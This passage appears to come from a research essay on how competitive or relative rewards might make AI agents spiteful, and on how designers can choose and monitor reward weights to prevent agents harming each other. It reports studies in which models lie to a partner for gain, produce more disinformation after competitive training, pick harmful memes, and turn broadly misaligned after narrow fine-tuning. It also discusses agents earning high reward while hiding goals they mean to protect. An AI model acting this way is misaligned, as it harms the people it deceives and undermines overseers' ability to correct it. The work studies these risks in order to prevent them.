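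One reason an agent might come to want others to lose is that spite can work as a commitment device. In the game of Chicken, a driver who would rather crash than see the other win never swerves. If other drivers know this, they swerve, and the spiteful driver earns 3 instead of the 1.92 that ordinary drivers average against each other. Two spiteful drivers crash and earn −10 each, so spite stops being an advantage once spiteful drivers make up about 9% of the population. Below that share, selection would favour them even if it acted on raw reward alone.

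Spite gives a driver an advantage in the game of chicken only if other drivers can tell that it is spiteful. A driver known never to swerve gets the same advantage whatever its reasons, so training might produce the stubborn behaviour without making the agent want others to lose.

Spite can also be a direct proxy for reward. If a designer keeps whichever agent scores highest, harming the others raises an agent's chance of being kept, so a desire to harm them would help it. Macé and colleagues extend this to zero-sum games, where an agent maximises its own reward by minimising its rival's.

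But in a pure contest, an agent that wants to win behaves identically to one that wants its rival to lose, so training can't favour either goal. Which one the agent ends up with depends on which is easier for its learning algorithm to represent. Subtracting the rival's reward in a general-sum game puts more pressure on the agent to want its rival to lose. In the sabotage game at κ = 0.75, an agent that cares only about its own raw reward will work and score badly, while one that wants its rival to lose will score well. By this reasoning, full-difference rewards in a game like the sabotage game should worry a designer more than chess does.

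Even without a competitive reward, a model may also pick up spite by imitating people, who often retaliate when it doesn't benefit them. Macé and colleagues note that a general wish to harm others is rare in humans, while a wish to punish perceived wrongdoing is widespread. Imitation should therefore produce vengeful models more often than indiscriminately hostile ones. Negotiators tend to overestimate how far their interests conflict, and a model could pick up that mistake, also by imitation, without any wish to harm.

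The last route is faulty generalisation. Suppose two agents learn to cooperate because each would retaliate forever against a defection. If neither defects during training, neither retaliates, so training never penalises overly harsh retaliation. The first accidental defection after training could then start a feud that benefits neither agent. Macé and colleagues suggest that a simple desire to punish might also be easier to learn than calculating when punishment is worthwhile.

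Language models sometimes generalise badly in a related way. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, after which it expressed a willingness to harm people in answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The same paper finds that models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned, so stopping training early can prevent the effect. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that harmful answers were most common on prompts that resembled the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance from that data and harmfulness. If spite spread in the same way, it would appear mainly in situations that resemble the original contests. But these models learned from examples of harmful text, not from rewards for winning, so the comparison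 is only suggestive.

### Why spite would make conflict costlier

Macé and colleagues worry about spite mainly because it could make powerful AI systems fight when they could have settled. A spiteful agent minds the destruction of resources less if its opponent loses them too, and it gains more from winning because the opponent ends up with less.

A small bargaining example shows the size of the effect. Two agents dispute a resource worth 10. If they fight, each loses 2 and has an even chance of winning the resource, so each expects 5 − 2 = 3. An agent that maximizes its raw reward accepts any share of at least 3. For an agent that subtracts κ times its rival's reward from its own, fighting is worth 3 − 3κ and a share s is worth s − κ(10 − s), so it accepts only shares of at least (3 + 7κ)/(1 + κ).

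| κ of both agents | Smallest share each accepts | Deals both accept (first agent's share) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 to 7 |
| 0.5 | 4.33 | 4.33 to 5.67 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 only |
| Above 1 | More than 5 | None |

Agents that know everything about each other could still settle at any level of spite κ up to 1. In practice, each has to guess what the other will accept, and a wrong guess becomes more likely as κ rises and the range of deals both would accept narrows. At κ = 1, any demand for more than half leads to a fight. The fight does the same damage at every κ, and Macé and colleagues note that spite doesn't by definition raise the expected losses from conflict.

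Spite can also block deals in a market. Suppose the highest bidder in an auction wins and pays the second-highest bid, and one bidder values the item at 10 and another at 6. The second bidder will lose anyway, but by bidding 9 instead of 6 it can cut the winner's gain from 4 to 1 at no cost to itself. Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents*, looked for auctions in which spiteful bidders do best by bidding honestly and nobody loses by taking part. They proved that if the auction must also treat all bidders alike, or always give the item to whoever values it most, the only such auction is one that never sells anything.

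The bargaining example also supports an objection that Macé and colleagues raise against themselves. If only the first agent has κ = 0.5, it accepts 4.33 or more while its rival still accepts 3, so its possible shares run from 4.33 to 7. If the two settle at the midpoint, the spiteful agent gets 5.67, compared with 5 if it had no spite. A designer who removed its spite would therefore lower its share by 0.67 and leave any people it was working for worse off.

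Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small, because other agents may not know how spiteful an AI is, or may have committed to a bargaining strategy before they find out. They also think reducing spite matters most when developers have failed to align the AI with human goals, and in that case a worse deal for the AI isn't necessarily a loss for humans. They conclude that reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to do harm.

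The first reply is in tension with the commitment route, which requires others to notice spite and give way to it. Both could hold if agents get to know each other well during training but face strangers afterwards. Otherwise, if the reply weakens the objection, it also removes one of the four reasons to expect spite. A practical difficulty is that designers want agents to punish some bad behaviour, and Macé and colleagues say that they still need a good way to distinguish spite from reasonable deterrence.

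### Would early training have a lasting effect?

Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because an agent has a reason to protect them, since it would stop pursuing its current goals if they changed. They assume that developers have already failed to give an AI the goals they intended, and ask whether training could at least make its goals less spiteful.

The answer depends on whether the order of training matters. If it does, the agent first acquires rough motivations, such as wanting to harm others in certain circumstances, and some of these later become a stable goal. By then the agent understands its training well enough to earn high reward while waiting for a chance to pursue that goal, so further training no longer changes the goal. Reducing competition early in training would then help, but only if developers can predict which motivations a training environment produces and what sort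 of goal they become.

If the order of training doesn't matter, the model's goal depends only on the reward and on the kinds of solutions the model tends to find. Less competitive rewards could still help at any point in training, but only if the model adopts a goal that resembles its reward, instead of pretending to, and that goal carries over to new situations as intended.

A sceptic could reply that developers who understood training this well would probably have aligned the AI in the first place, but they would need to predict only one feature of its goals, which is somewhat easier than aligning it. Macé and colleagues say they aren't confident that this prediction will be possible.

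The closest evidence suggests that later training can easily overwrite early influences. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers altered what language models read about AI during their initial training. This changed the models' usual behaviour, but all four models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, including models that had behaved much better beforehand. If spite were equally easy to overwrite, later training could remove it. The experiment doesn't test the harder case, in which a model works to protect its goals.

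### Language models that see a peer ahead of them

Two recent studies show how already trained language models behave in competitive situations when someone else is ahead. Neither study trained the models further, so they can't show that competitive rewards cause spite.

In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) looked for envy in eight models. Each model chose one of four options that gave points to itself and to another model. The researchers then told it that it was ahead or behind, by a little or a lot, and let it change its choice. Finally, they showed it a choice supposedly made by the other model and let it change its choice again. They used three payoff tables, with 896 conversations for each. In every cell below, the model's own points come first.

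| Payoff table | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Constant gap" | 5, 7 | 4, 2 | 1, −1 | −3, −5 |
| "Increasing gap" | 5, 7 | 4, 1 | 2, −2 | −1, −6 |
| "Decreasing gap" | 5, 9 | 4, 1 | 1, −2 | −3, −4 |

The table names are misleading. In the "constant gap" table, option A leaves the model 2 points behind its peer, while the other options leave it 2 points ahead. The choices are clearer if we ask which option is best for a model that maximizes its own points minus κ times its peer's points.

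| Payoff table | A is best | B is best | C is best | D is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Constant gap" | κ below 0.20 | 0.20 to 1 | Only in a tie at 1 | Above 1 |
| "Increasing gap" | κ below 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.67 | 0.67 to 0.75 | Above 0.75 |
| "Decreasing gap" | κ below 0.13 | 0.13 to 1 | 1 to 2 | Above 2 |

Choosing B over A is mildly competitive, because the model gives up 1 point and its peer loses at least 5. In the first table, a model that chooses C over B gives up another 3 points to make its peer lose another 3, so its lead stays the same.

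| Model | Behaviour that the researchers report |
|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | Gave up points to hurt its peer, and became more aggressive when behind |
| Qwen-3 | In one conversation, switched from A to C after an aggressive move by its peer |
| GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash | Changed options to balance their own points against the gap |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 | Kept choosing B in the first two tables, on ethical grounds |
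| Mistral-Small-3.2 | Reliably chose B, citing fairness |
| Grok-3-mini | Put its own points first |

Llama's behaviour looks most like spite. Qwen's switch to C is also striking, since B would have given it the same lead and 3 more points. The labels are less reliable. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call Mistral cooperative for choosing B, but say that Claude and DeepSeek maximised their advantage by making the same choice. Their measure of "self-first" behaviour rises as a model gives up more of its own points. One of the choices they present as envious rests on an arithmetic mistake. DeepSeek picked an option worth −3 to itself and −4 to its peer, and explained that this left the peer ahead by a point.

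The researchers also told the models in the prompt that they were in a 100-point evaluation, and kept updating them on who was ahead. A model that sacrificed points may have concluded that the task was to beat its peer. The researchers gave the models envy questionnaires too, and average ratings on one ranged from 4.73 to 6.73 out of 7. These ratings are weak evidence because the models were responding to ready-made statements, such as that they could hardly stand a particular rival being cleverer than they were.

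Small changes in wording can have large effects in such games. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models cooperated almost every time in a Prisoner's Dilemma with actions called "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the researchers renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square", all four models mixed the two actions erratically. Results for one model may also not carry over to its successor. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5%, which shifted unpredictably between versions.

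### A tournament where harm didn't pay

In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten models competed to post popular memes. In each round, an agent read about a news event, then picked a meme and an online community to post it in. It earned points, called karma, based on how well the post did. Some memes were harmful, such as those with slurs or false claims about a public figure. These could earn the most karma, but the simulated platform removed them 30% of the time. All the agents could see each other's karma.

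The three leading agents chose harmful memes in 22% to 23% of rounds, while the bottom two did so in 88% and 92%. The researchers replaced the result of each harmful choice with that agent's average result from high-quality, harmless memes, and found that nine of the ten agents would have earned more. The last-placed agent, Gemma3-27B, finished with 32,465 karma and would have gained another 25,048.

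As in the test for spite, the agents kept doing harm that lowered their own reward, but the harm fell on the people who saw the memes and took nothing directly from rival agents. The agents also didn't know the payoffs. Sakib and colleagues had made harmful memes the worse choice on average for every event, and they think the agents wrongly expected such memes to increase their reward. If so, the agents chose harm as a mistaken means of earning reward, not as an end in itself.

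Agents above the median karma chose harmful memes about as often (37.2%) as those below it (37.8%), so there is no sign of envy. Agents chose harmful memes more often after a removal (63.3%) than after a round without one (34.5%), but this is not clear evidence of defiance. The agents that chose the most harmful memes also had more posts removed, which would produce a difference even if no agent reacted to a removal.

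In a separate experiment, three models had no rivals to beat but were warned that agents earning less than a fixed amount of karma would be eliminated. The warning raised harmful choices by 29 percentage points on average, compared with 9 points for a higher karma target alone.

### Training on competition and testing elsewhere

To find out whether competitive rewards cause spite, researchers have to train a model on them and then test it on a different task. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did the first step. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. They then trained the model on the winning message and discarded the other. This training signal is relative because a message succeeds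 only by beating its competitor, however good or bad both are.

The trained models became slightly more persuasive and also less honest. With the method that also trained models to predict readers' comments, the share of messages with problems changed as follows.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
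| Election disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates, covering five kinds of problem in two models, rose after training. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and Llama's rate of social media disinformation fell. El and Zou tested the models on new products, candidates and stories, but always on the task they had been trained on. The harm again fell on readers, and neither message could be written in response to the other, so a model couldn't sacrifice anything to hurt a rival. The main comparison is with the models before training, so it doesn't show whether rewarding messages for readers' absolute ratings of their quality would have led to the same exaggerations.

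In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025) trained a language model to maximise its own payoff, rather than a relative reward, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Its opponent was cooperative, and it learned to defect. On other tasks, including dividing money with someone and a measure of social value orientation, the model had become more selfish and individualistic. This is good evidence that training on one game can change how a model treats others elsewhere. However, the study reports only selfishness, which is indifference to others' losses. A spiteful agent would give up some of its own payoff to make others lose.

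An agent trained only on its own reward can still hurt its partner. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* describes a small model trained this way in a game where two players divide coins, and hands of rock, paper or scissors determine who values the coins more. Playing against the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and used this to justify taking more. Its partner believed it and lost out. The model's reward did not subtract its partner's, and the model gained from every lie that worked, so greed is enough to explain the lying, without spite.

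| Study | What the competing models learned from | Tested on other tasks? | Could they pay to harm a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramamoorthy and colleagues | Nothing, prompts only | No | Yes |
| Sakib and colleagues | Nothing, prompts only | No | No |
| El and Zou | Which of two messages won | No | No |
| Jiao and colleagues | Own payoff | Yes | Yes, in the orientation measure |
| *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* | Own payoff | No | No |

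Only El and Zou trained on a relative reward, and their tests couldn't have detected spite. The zero-sum self-play studies described earlier tested their models on other tasks, but those were reasoning problems with no one to harm. *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes a more direct attempt by the Center on Long-Term Risk to test whether reinforcement learning in constant-sum games generalises to spitefulness, but the group had not published the results at that point.

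## How can a designer use relative rewards without mutual harm?

Even if competitive rewards don't give agents a lasting preference for harming others, agents can still learn to harm each other during training. A designer can guard against this by making a few decisions in order, starting with whether the task needs protection.

### Is the task already a contest?

In a pure contest, where the raw rewards always add up to the same total, subtraction is harmless, so the designer can choose any positive κ. The same is true in practice if the designer cares only about winning, as in Dota 2. But if the agents can gain or lose together in ways the designer cares about, the size of κ matters.

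A game's rules don't always settle this. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested three games by mixing cooperative and selfish policies in every proportion and measuring what each kind earned. In one of them, the mushroom game described earlier, red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, while green ones give 2, split among everyone. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. Even selfish agents were generally better off with the cooperative policies, although the rewards look like those of a social dilemma, and the group earned most when exactly one member was selfish.

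A designer can run a similar check by swapping in different trained policies and recording the sum of the raw rewards. If the sum changes, the task isn't a pure contest.

### Choosing κ

Next, the designer lists the acts by which one agent can lower the other's raw reward, and estimates how much the agent gives up (c) and how much its rival loses (h) for each. An act raises the agent's relative reward once κ exceeds c/h, so κ has to stay below the smallest ratio on the list. The list should include withholding help, such as refusing a deal that would benefit both agents.

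Suppose two warehouse robots share a charger, and each earns a reward of 1 for every parcel it delivers. The last three columns of the table show how each action changes a robot's shaped reward.

| Act | c | h | c/h | κ = 0.2 | κ = 0.3 | κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on the charger too long | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +1 |
| Blocking an aisle | 2 | 5 | 0.40 | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
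| Scattering parcels in the rival's path | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | −2.2 | −1.8 | −1 |

At κ = 0.2, a robot doesn't gain from any of the acts. At 0.3, it gains by hogging the charger, and at 0.5 it also gains by blocking aisles.

These figures are averages, and an agent can choose when to act. When few parcels are waiting and the rival's battery is nearly empty, hogging the charger might lower the robot's own reward by 0.5 and its rival's by 5. The ratio is then 0.1, so κ must be below 0.1. Acts can also do more damage in combination than separately.

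The designer can estimate c and h with the paired simulations that Tran and Yu used to test price cuts. The designer forces the harmful act in one copy of the simulation but not the other, then compares what each agent earns afterwards. To find harmful acts that nobody thought of, the designer can train one agent with a very high κ against partners that learn from their raw rewards, and watch how it lowers their scores.

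Now suppose a robot leaving the charger can switch it off, which doesn't affect the robot's own reward but lowers its rival's by 3. The ratio of the robot's loss to its rival's is zero, so every positive κ rewards the act. At κ = 0.05 the robot gains only 0.15 each time, but it has no reason to hold back. The designer can remove the act, for example by making the charger restart automatically, or subtract more than 0.15 from the robot's shaped reward each time. If the penalty came out of the raw reward instead, the other robot would benefit from it and might try to provoke the act.

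Acts like this exist in standard test games. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Harvest with 12 agents, where an agent can freeze others for 25 steps without a reward penalty. If every agent collects apples at the same steady rate, the shooter gives up one step of harvesting and its target loses 25. With two agents, firing would raise the shooter's relative reward if κ were above 0.04, the ratio of the two losses. With 12 agents, if κ times the others' average reward is subtracted, the threshold is 0.44 for freezing one agent and 0.15 for freezing three. An agent with no apples nearby gives up nothing by firing, so no positive κ is completely safe.

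In other games, agents can gain by harming each other even with raw rewards. Altmann and colleagues also used the Coin Game, in which an agent earns 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is another agent's colour, that agent loses 2. Subtracting the rival's reward, weighted by κ, raises the gain from taking a rival's coin from 1 to 1 + 2κ. Lowering κ to zero still leaves the gain of 1, so the designer has to give agents a reason to care about each other's losses.

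A κ below the smallest ratio keeps a good outcome stable but can still make it harder to reach, as in the stag hunt. The designer should therefore use the smallest κ that serves the purpose.

### What to record

During training, the designer should record each agent's raw reward, the sum of all raw rewards, and how often each harmful act occurs. Here is an invented log of the two robots training on the full-difference reward (κ = 1).

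| Training updates | First robot's parcels | Second robot's parcels | Total | First robot's shaped reward | Times a robot hogged the charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 26 | 55 | 3 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 16 | 19 | 35 | −3 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 14 |

The shaped reward stays close to zero while deliveries fall from 80 to 10. Charger hogging accounts for the entire fall, as the last column shows. The pair loses 5 parcels each time a robot hogs the charger, and 14 × 5 = 70.

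A smaller κ makes the decline easier to see, but not always by much. At κ = 0.9, the average shaped reward would fall from 4 to 0.5, which could be hard to detect in noisy data. The designer should also record rewards before any normalisation. Altmann and colleagues, for example, rescale the returns in each training stage to average zero, which would hide a decline in raw rewards too.

The designer should then repeat the training at several values of κ. The designer can follow the method of Willis and colleagues, who studied reward sharing by training agents selfishly, then changing the reward in stages to find the setting at which the group's total recovered. A designer could raise κ from zero with agents that cooperate, and separately lower it with agents that already harm each other. If the total collapses at 0.4 on the way up but recovers only at 0.2 on the way down, the outcome between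 those values depends on how the agents behave at the start, and 0.2 is the safer limit.

Each setting needs several runs. At one setting in the Willis study, the group's total had a mean of 208 and a standard deviation of 231, so a single run could have been badly misleading.

### Offering an agent the chance to do harm

The test for spite described earlier is a more direct check, because it lets an agent give up some of its own reward to harm someone else. Economists have used this design with people since at least 2001, calling it the money-burning game. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants could spend their own tokens to reduce a bonus that someone else had earned. Each token spent removed 5 from the bonus, and the researchers told participants that nobody would gain from this.

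A tester can estimate the κ an agent is acting on by varying how much of its own reward the agent must give up to reduce its rival's. Suppose the tester offers to remove 10 from the rival's reward if the agent gives up 1, 3, 6 or 9 of its own. An agent that accepts at 1 and 3 but refuses at 6 is behaving as if its κ were between 0.3 and 0.6. An agent trained at κ = 0.5 should behave this way. If it also accepts at 6 or 9, it is harming its rival more than its reward justifies, whether from confusion, habit or spite.

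The tester should then repeat the offers with only raw rewards at stake, and the agent must be able to observe the change. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) addressed a similar problem by randomly varying how much agents shared their rewards, giving them noisy information about the amounts, and then testing them with no sharing. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents cooperated with copies of themselves and defected more against a player that always defected, while agents trained without sharing always defected. Baker used only positive sharing weights but notes that negative ones are possible. A designer could similarly train agents on many values of κ, tell them the current value, and offer the harmful act at κ = 0.

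In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), language models faced a similar choice. A model could give up 6 points to remove 30 from its partner, but only after the partner had failed to share. This tests willingness to punish, so a test for spite should use a partner who has done nothing wrong.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) had models play a public goods game in which they could pay to punish each other. Agents that contributed more were punished more. Each extra token contributed brought 0.62 more units of punishment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.41 more with a 14-billion-parameter model. Where this pattern was strongest, it appeared in the first round, before any punishment had occurred, so it wasn't retaliation. Adding the useless option from the earlier test would help show whether the models had simply misunderstood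 the game.

### Comparing an agent with agents elsewhere

If a safe κ is too small to be useful, the best alternative depends on why the designer wanted a relative reward.

| Alternative | What it keeps | What it loses or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average of agents elsewhere | The original incentives, with less shared luck | No pressure to beat a rival |
| Add a share of the group's reward | Shared losses, and a reason to help | Less feedback on each agent's own actions |
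| Transfer reward between agents | The same incentives, with total reward unchanged | Binding agreements and a common unit |
| Let agents pay or penalise each other | Responses to particular acts | Payments of the right size, and often honest reports |

To cancel luck, the designer can subtract the average reward of agents that don't interact with the learner from the learner's own reward. Suppose two separate forests have the same weather. The villagers in the first ruin their forest and earn 2 each, while those in the second hold back and earn 3. A good season adds 5 to everyone's earnings. A villager in the first forest then has a shaped reward of 7 − 8 = −1, the same as the 2 − 3 = −1 it would receive without the good season. The subtraction removes the effect of the weather while still penalising the damage to the forest. Subtracting the reward of a neighbour in the same forest would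 give 0 in both cases.

As in Oesterheld's two-group tournament, this works only if the groups can't affect each other later. It also reduces noise only if the rewards are correlated closely enough. The designer still needs to watch the raw rewards, because the average shaped reward would again be zero if the villagers ruined both forests.

### Sharing and transferring reward

If the agents need a reason to look after each other, the designer can make them share rewards. Suppose each of two agents keeps a fraction s of its raw reward and gives the rest to the other. It then receives

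s × own reward + (1 − s) × other's reward

Dividing the shared reward by s gives the subtraction rule with κ = −(1 − s)/s, so sharing is subtraction with a negative weight. In the forest game, overcutting raises a villager's own reward by 1 and lowers the other's by 2, so it lowers the villager's shared reward when s is below 2/3. At s = 0.6, a villager that overcuts alone receives 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8, less than the 3 it would get if both held back.

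Adding a share of the other agent's reward to an agent's own, without taking it from the other, gives the same incentives as a transfer. But a transfer leaves the total reward unchanged, so agents with different owners could agree to one. They would need a common unit of value and a binding contract. In their earlier paper, Willis and colleagues point out that such a contract won't appeal to everyone. A driver in Chicken who is confident that the other will swerve has no reason to share. Agreements can also hurt outsiders, as when firms collude.

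Agents in larger groups usually have to share more of their reward. Willis and colleagues extended a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the others' combined reward by 3. If everyone shares equally with everyone else, two agents can each keep up to 75% of their reward without gaining an incentive to defect, but seven can keep only 33%. If each agent's cooperation benefits just one other agent, the recipient can share its reward directly with the agent that helped it, and all of them can keep 75% however large the group is.

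In 2025, Willis and colleagues trained groups of seven agents in Harvest and Cleanup. The agents began with selfish policies, and the researchers gradually reduced the fraction of reward each agent kept. The table gives the group's average total over five runs.

| Fraction kept | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | not reported |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
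| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

The Harvest agents recovered once they kept 29% or less of their rewards. At 29%, each agent valued another agent's apple at about 40% of one of its own. In Cleanup, the best result came when agents kept 25%. In one run, an agent cleaned full-time, ate no apples, and received reward only from the others' shares. Even with sharing, the group of seven in Harvest earned less than a single agent had earned alone, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of coordinating.

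Agents can earn more when they share most of their reward than when they share all of it. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) trained six agents in Cleanup. When each agent's reward was entirely the group's average, agents earned 230.3 each, averaged over eight runs. When it was 80% the group's average and 20% their own, they earned 305.5, or 33% more. With full sharing, typically four agents cleaned and only two picked apples, because the cleaners already received so much reward that they never learned to pick. Adding the small personal reward led two of the cleaners to pick apples instead.

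Sharing only within pairs worked nearly as well. Agents that received 20% of their own reward and 80% of their pair's average earned 299.4. In two of the three pairs, one member cleaned and the other picked.

Full sharing can also be unfair if the agents share rewards only as a training signal and each keeps what it earns. In *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021) found that agents trained purely for the group's benefit sometimes let one agent collect all the reward. They compare this to a self-driving car that would wait at a crossroads forever if that reduced the average journey time. Agents that gave some weight to their own reward were sometimes both fairer and more efficient. A designer should therefore record both the total raw reward and how evenly it is spread. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness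 Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) proposes building both altruism and fairness into the shared reward.

A designer who controls only one agent can still make good outcomes more likely by making that agent care about its partners' rewards, as Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) showed in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*. In the stag hunt used earlier, a hunter that counts only its own reward needs to be 75% sure that its partner will hunt the stag before it does the same. If it adds its partner's full reward to its own, it needs to be only 37.5% sure.

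Agents can also learn how much to share. In *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020), each agent starts with only its own reward and adjusts how much of the others' rewards it mixes in when its results get worse. *D3C* rules out negative weights so that agents can't learn incentives to harm each other, which means banning any κ above zero.

### Peer incentives when rewards change

Agents can reward each other for particular acts instead of sharing everything they earn. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which one agent must pull a lever, losing 1, before another can leave through a door and earn 10. Agents that learned independently never earned a positive reward. If the agent at the door gave the other 2 for pulling the lever, it would keep 8 and the lever-puller would end up with 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning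 has trouble discovering such incentives because they take many episodes to change the recipient's behaviour, so Yang and colleagues' agents estimate how an incentive will affect what the recipient learns.

Such payments can stop working if the scale of the rewards changes. Altmann and colleagues demonstrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other agent gets −3. In a method called MATE, agents exchange tokens of fixed value, which must be worth at least 1 to make cooperation worthwhile in this game. In one test, the rewards grew fivefold during training, so the tokens would have needed to be worth at least 5.

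Altmann and colleagues' method, DRIVE, uses differences in reward instead. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbour. The neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The first agent adds this reply to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. A lone defector reports 0, and if its victim has been averaging −3, the reply is −3. The defector ends up with −3 and the victim with 0. Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does, and multiplying all the rewards by five doesn't change this.

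The researchers tested four patterns of changing rewards, with 20 runs of each method. DRIVE was largely unaffected by three of them. In the fourth, cooperation dipped whenever rewards came close to zero, then recovered. MATE got worse in every case but one and sometimes did worse than agents with no incentives. When rewards didn't change, MATE performed about as well as DRIVE.

Subtraction with a fixed κ also keeps working when every agent's reward is multiplied by the same factor, because c and h grow together, but not when only one agent's rewards change. Fixed penalties, such as the one for switching off the charger, need adjusting in both cases.

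DRIVE's main weakness is that it relies on honest reports. Altmann and colleagues argue that an agent gains no stable advantage by withholding its reward, but in their two-player analysis, a defector that withholds its reward avoids the penalty entirely. In the game above, it would keep 0 instead of receiving −3. A designer who trains all the agents can avoid this by calculating the exchange centrally, but agents with different owners would need a way to verify each other's reports.
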